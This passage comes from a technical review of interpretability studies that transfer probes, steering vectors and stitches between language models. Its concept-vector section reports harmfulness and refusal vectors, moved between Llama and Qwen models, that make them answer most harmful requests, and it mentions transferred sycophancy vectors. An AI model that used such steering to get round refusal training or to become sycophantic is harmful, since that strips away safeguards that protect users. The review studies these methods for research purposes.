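Ablation changes the score by −(w · h)(u · w), and steering changes it by α(u · v). Both changes are zero if the direction is at right angles to u, no matter how accurate the probe is.

A weak effect is harder to interpret than a strong one. Suppose the activation holds two copies of a statement's truth value, h = (t, t), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The probe (0, 1) is perfectly accurate. If u = (1, 0), the model doesn't use the second copy, and ablating it changes nothing. If u = (1, 1), the model uses both copies, and ablating the second halves every score u · h from 2t to t. No score changes sign, so no answer changes either.

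The best direction for reading a property also differs from the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from ones that correct for variation within each class to the mean-shift direction. The best direction for steering was closer to the mean-shift end than the best direction for probing. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that the mean-shift direction had a far larger causal effect than the direction from logistic regression.

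Probes and steering vectors need different maps between models. If the second model's activations are g = Ah, a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same scores, while a steering vector v must become Av to make the same change. For example, if the second coordinate is three times as large in the second model and the first is unchanged, the probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 1/3), but the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). The two maps agree, up to overall scale, only when A is a rotation or reflection times a constant.

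### A shared signal with little effect

The main evidence that models share information without using it comes from Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding*. They compared models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Their main analysis covers all 91 pairs of 14 models.

CKA was higher on the 201 hard problems, which at most four models solved (0.897), than on the 224 easy ones, which at least ten solved (0.830). Usama and Chang argue that models converge most where their reasoning fails. But the gap varied across the four datasets, from 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions to 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 in mathematics. The average of these gaps is 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap of 0.067. Much of the overall gap may therefore arise because the hard and easy groups contain different mixtures of the datasets.

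CKA between models was 0.875 before the layer where a probe for correct answers first beat chance, and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process their input should carry over between models, but findings about later reasoning probably won't. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, but don't reconcile it with the 0.274. All the activations come from the last token of the prompt, so none of these values measure similarity while the models generate text.

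Untrained networks of the same designs had a higher CKA (0.864) than the trained ones (0.612), so a high raw score can arise without any learning.

To test whether models share information about correctness, Usama and Chang trained probes on one model to predict whether its answer would be right, then applied them to another model. Accuracy averaged 66 percent, about three points above the 62.9 percent they would have got by always guessing the more common outcome. They don't explain how they applied a probe to a model of a different width. They also report no text-only baseline. Some datasets are easier than others, so a probe that only detected which dataset a problem came from could also beat 62.9 percent.

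They then ablated the directions that the probe relied on, at the layer where it worked best. On the five problems that all 14 models solved, 1.5 percent of predictions changed. This is about one changed answer, since five problems in 14 models give at most 70 predictions. On the problems that at least ten models solved, an average of 5.5 percent of predictions changed across eight models, with a range of 3 to 7 percent. There were 60 to 100 of these problems per model.

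Usama and Chang conclude that the shared information about correctness plays almost no causal role. There are several other possible explanations:

- **Redundancy.** They ablated one layer. Other directions may carry the same information, and later layers can restore it from earlier tokens.
- **Easy problems.** They tested only problems that the model and most others had solved. Models probably answer these with a wide margin, so an ablation could lower the probability of the right answer a lot without changing the answer.
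- **The wrong direction.** They used logistic regression, which often finds directions that predict well but have little causal effect.
- **The wrong output.** A signal that an answer is likely to be right need not help to produce the answer. It might instead affect how confident the model sounds or whether it declines to answer, which they didn't measure.

The experiment also lacks two controls. Ablating random directions would show whether the 5.5 percent is more than general damage would cause, and ablating a direction with a known causal role would show whether the method can detect one. Switching off single attention heads changed up to 63 percent of answers in one model, so the answers can change. But switching off a head disrupts much more than information about correctness.

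The study is a good reason not to infer that models use information just because a transferred probe can decode it, but it does not show that they don't use it.

### Steering vectors for language

A transferred vector that produces a specific change in behaviour is stronger evidence than a failed ablation. Chen and colleagues tried to change the language of a model's replies this way. For each of 20 European languages, they took the difference between one Gemma-2 model's average activations on that language and on English, and used their stitch to map it into the other Gemma-2 model. They then set each activation's component along the vector to its average value for text in that language. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language. The table shows how often the model replied in the intended language.

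| Language | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Without steering, at most 1 percent of replies were in the intended language. Random damage is very unlikely to make a model reply in German, so the successes are convincing. The failures probably come more from the stitching map than from the models, because both models can be steered into Greek with their own vectors, and Greek is rare in the web text used to fit the map.

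The French result shows that the performance of a model's own vector is not always a reliable upper limit for a transferred one. In the 9B model, the transferred vector worked far better than the model's own, and the same happened for Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. Something about the model's own vectors, perhaps their strength, was badly suited to it.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, next to formatting tokens that the stitch was not trained on.

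Language steering also replicates across developers when researchers build a new vector in each model. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), these vectors switched replies completely between English and Chinese in models from four families, with at least one combination of layer and strength. But the layers where steering worked best differed widely, so the function replicated better than the position, as with Trott's attention heads.

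### Concept vectors between model families

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, moved vectors for eleven concepts between Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The concepts included harmfulness, happiness, refusal and sycophancy. They fitted a least-squares map for each pair of models, first on the texts that define the concept and then on texts for a different concept. The table shows the share of harmful replies to 50 harmful requests. Where there are two figures, they come from different source models.

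| Target model | No steering | Own vector | Transferred, map fitted on harmfulness texts | Transferred, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

With the first kind of map, transferred vectors do as well as the target's own, but the method almost guarantees this. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the texts that define a concept. For seven of the concepts, the steering vector is the mean-shift direction, a weighted sum of the activations that can be written as cᵀX for a list of weights c. The datasets contain at most 1,000 examples each, while the activations have at least 3,584 coordinates. With so few texts, least squares can find a map T that fits them exactly, so that XT = Y. The transferred vector is then

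(cᵀX)T = cᵀY

If the same texts are used both to define the steering vector and to fit the map between models, the transferred vector is the target's own steering vector, computed from its own activations. The results fit this explanation. For survival instinct in Llama-2, the model's own vector scored 60.00 percent, and the two transferred vectors scored 59.95 and 59.97 percent.

For the other four concepts, including harmfulness, the vector is a principal component of the differences between paired texts. This is still a weighted sum of the source's activations, so the map turns it into the same weighted sum of the target's activations. That also makes it less surprising that, in their experiments, a harmfulness vector from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters made the 7B model produce harmful replies more than 85 percent of the time, although the vector never got above 54 percent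 in the small model.

The second kind of map is the stronger test because it was fitted without examples of the concept. Vectors transferred with it produced harmful replies 51 percent of the time on average, compared with 94 percent for the first kind. The 51 percent rate is still far above the rate without steering, which is good evidence that the direction does partly the same thing in each model.

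Across all the concepts, Huang and colleagues count 4 failures in 216 cases with the first kind of map and 17 in 216 with the second. Their main tables contain only 108 transferred results for each kind, and 10 with the first and 22 with the second are worse than no steering. In all 10 cases with the first kind, the target model's own vector was also worse than no steering, so the steering method failed even without transfer.

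A steering vector can also mean different things in different models when its labels depend on each model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker built a vector from questions that a model answered correctly and questions that it did not. The model had declined to answer most of the second group, from 68 percent in Gemma to 92 percent in Qwen. The vector therefore mainly separates declining from answering correctly, and to a different degree in each model.

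Other ways of relating models give similar results. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a dictionary of features shared by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to translate a sycophancy vector from the first to the second, and both models became sycophantic in similar ways. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) moved emotion vectors between models that process both images and text. With maps fitted on 3,000 general photographs, the transferred vectors worked even when they only modestly resembled the target model's own vectors, though mapping did not help every pair of models.

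### One rotation for many words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, avoided the problem of fitting and testing on the same concept. They began with directions that affect the output by construction. For each word t, they computed

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

Here uₜ is the vector that the output stage uses to score the word, and J is the Jacobian averaged over many texts, a matrix that describes how a small change at a given layer alters the final activation. Adding a small vector δ at that layer changes the word's score by about vₜ · δ, so vₜ is the direction that raises that score most.

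For each of 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, one study fitted a single rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so the study compared the transferred vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector.

| Map | Rank correlation, middle layers | Rank correlation, late layers |
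|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map based on output vectors alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Two models could agree simply because their output vectors arrange words in similar ways, which is why the third row matters. That similarity accounts for much of the agreement in late layers, where the rotation adds only 0.04. Between a fifth and a third of the way through the network, the map based on output vectors scores 0.44 to 0.48, while the full method reaches about 0.85, so the intermediate layers must also transform these directions in similar ways.

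The word directions of different families were also most alike in late layers, with a debiased CKA of 0.78 compared with 0.50 at the first layer. This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of similarity in later layers, although the two studies used different inputs and compared different vectors.

The rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which has only processed text, and rotated it for use in Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. They added the rotated vector to Qwen3-VL-2B's representation of one half of an image that showed a dog in each half. Across 24 such pairs of objects, the model's answer for the altered half was the new object 92 percent of the time. The rate was 100 percent with Qwen3-VL-2B's own vectors and 0 percent with shuffled rotations.

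Because Qwen3-VL learned from text as well as images, the test was repeated with 19 image classifiers trained without any text. A language model's vector raised the odds of the intended category by a factor of about 20, compared with about 700,000 for the classifier's own vector. On a logarithmic scale, the transferred vector had 23 percent of the effect, and two thirds of that also went to closely related categories.

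Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation works so well. Most transformers divide each activation by its length before passing it to a layer. If a matrix M transforms the residual stream, the next layer's weights can compensate only if M changes every activation's length by the same factor, so M must be a rotation or reflection combined with uniform rescaling. This constraint weakens the argument that similarity measures should ignore uneven stretching, at least within the residual stream. The constraint fixes the angles within each model but does not explain why two separately trained models have similar angles, which they leave as a conjecture.

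These results make it more plausible that a truth direction could play the same role in several models, but the experiments didn't test a truth direction. They used directions that promote single words, while a truth probe's direction comes from labels and may hardly affect the model's output.

### When the effect depends on the receiving model

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports that good alignment did not guarantee a causal effect. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small neural networks to map a question's activation from one model into another, then inserted the mapped activation halfway through the second model's layers. The second model received only the prompt "Answer:" and generated up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if, among 20 questions, the original question had the representation closest to that of the generated text. The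 control inserted the activation for a different question.

| Source and target | Correct match from mapped activation alone | Success after insertion | Success in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All three maps did far better than the 5 percent expected by chance, but only one produced a detectable change in the generated text. Even with that map, the text was usually related to the question without answering it. When given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

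The positive result is fragile because it rests on seven successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. The trials are ten questions, each run three times, but the test treats all 30 as independent, which probably overstates the evidence.

The failures in Mistral are also ambiguous, because Cárdenas Piepereit did not insert Mistral's own activations for the same questions. If those also had no effect, the problem would be the intervention itself, such as its layer or its restriction to one token. The study therefore shows that alignment is not enough for this intervention to work, but not that architecture explains the difference, because Mistral also differed from Phi-3-mini in size and in whether it had been trained to follow instructions.

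### Why a working stitch can mislead

One model (the end model) may work well with stitched activations from another (the front model) even if the two represent the task differently. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) explains why, citing a finding by Smith and colleagues that image networks trained to rely on different visual cues can still be stitched together.

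For example, suppose a front model encodes only whether a city and a country are closely associated, while an end model uses a truth direction. On statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", association and truth always agree. A stitch trained on these statements can create a match between the models by copying the association signal into the end model's truth direction, and the combined model will answer them all correctly. But it will answer "TRUE" to "The city of Paris is not in France", because the front model never encoded truth.

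How far this can happen depends on the stitch's training target. A stitch trained to produce the right labels, or to copy the end model's outputs, can use any signal that produces them. A stitch trained to reproduce the end model's activations, like the one Chen and colleagues used, has less freedom. But Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that it can err in the other direction, because it treats all differences in activation alike, including ones that the later layers ignore. They propose a compromise that also matches the activations at each later layer of the end model.

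Their stricter test checks whether the two models ignore the same differences between inputs.

1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the front model gives it almost the same activation as a real image.
2. Do this for every training image. The front model can hardly tell the new images from the originals.
3. Train the stitch on the new images, using the end model's own responses to them as the target.
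4. Test the combined model on ordinary images.

If the end model relies on the same cues as the front model, it will respond to each new image much as it does to the original, and the stitch will work on ordinary images. If it relies on other cues, it will respond differently to the new images, and the stitch will learn the wrong correspondence. In tests on small image classifiers, this method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed between networks trained on different cues. It also showed that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

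Nobody has yet applied this test to truth probes. Text is harder to adjust gradually than an image, but researchers could search for pairs of statements that the first model barely distinguishes and check whether the second model distinguishes them. A simpler safeguard, which also applies to transferred probes, is to fit the stitch on general text and test it on negated statements.
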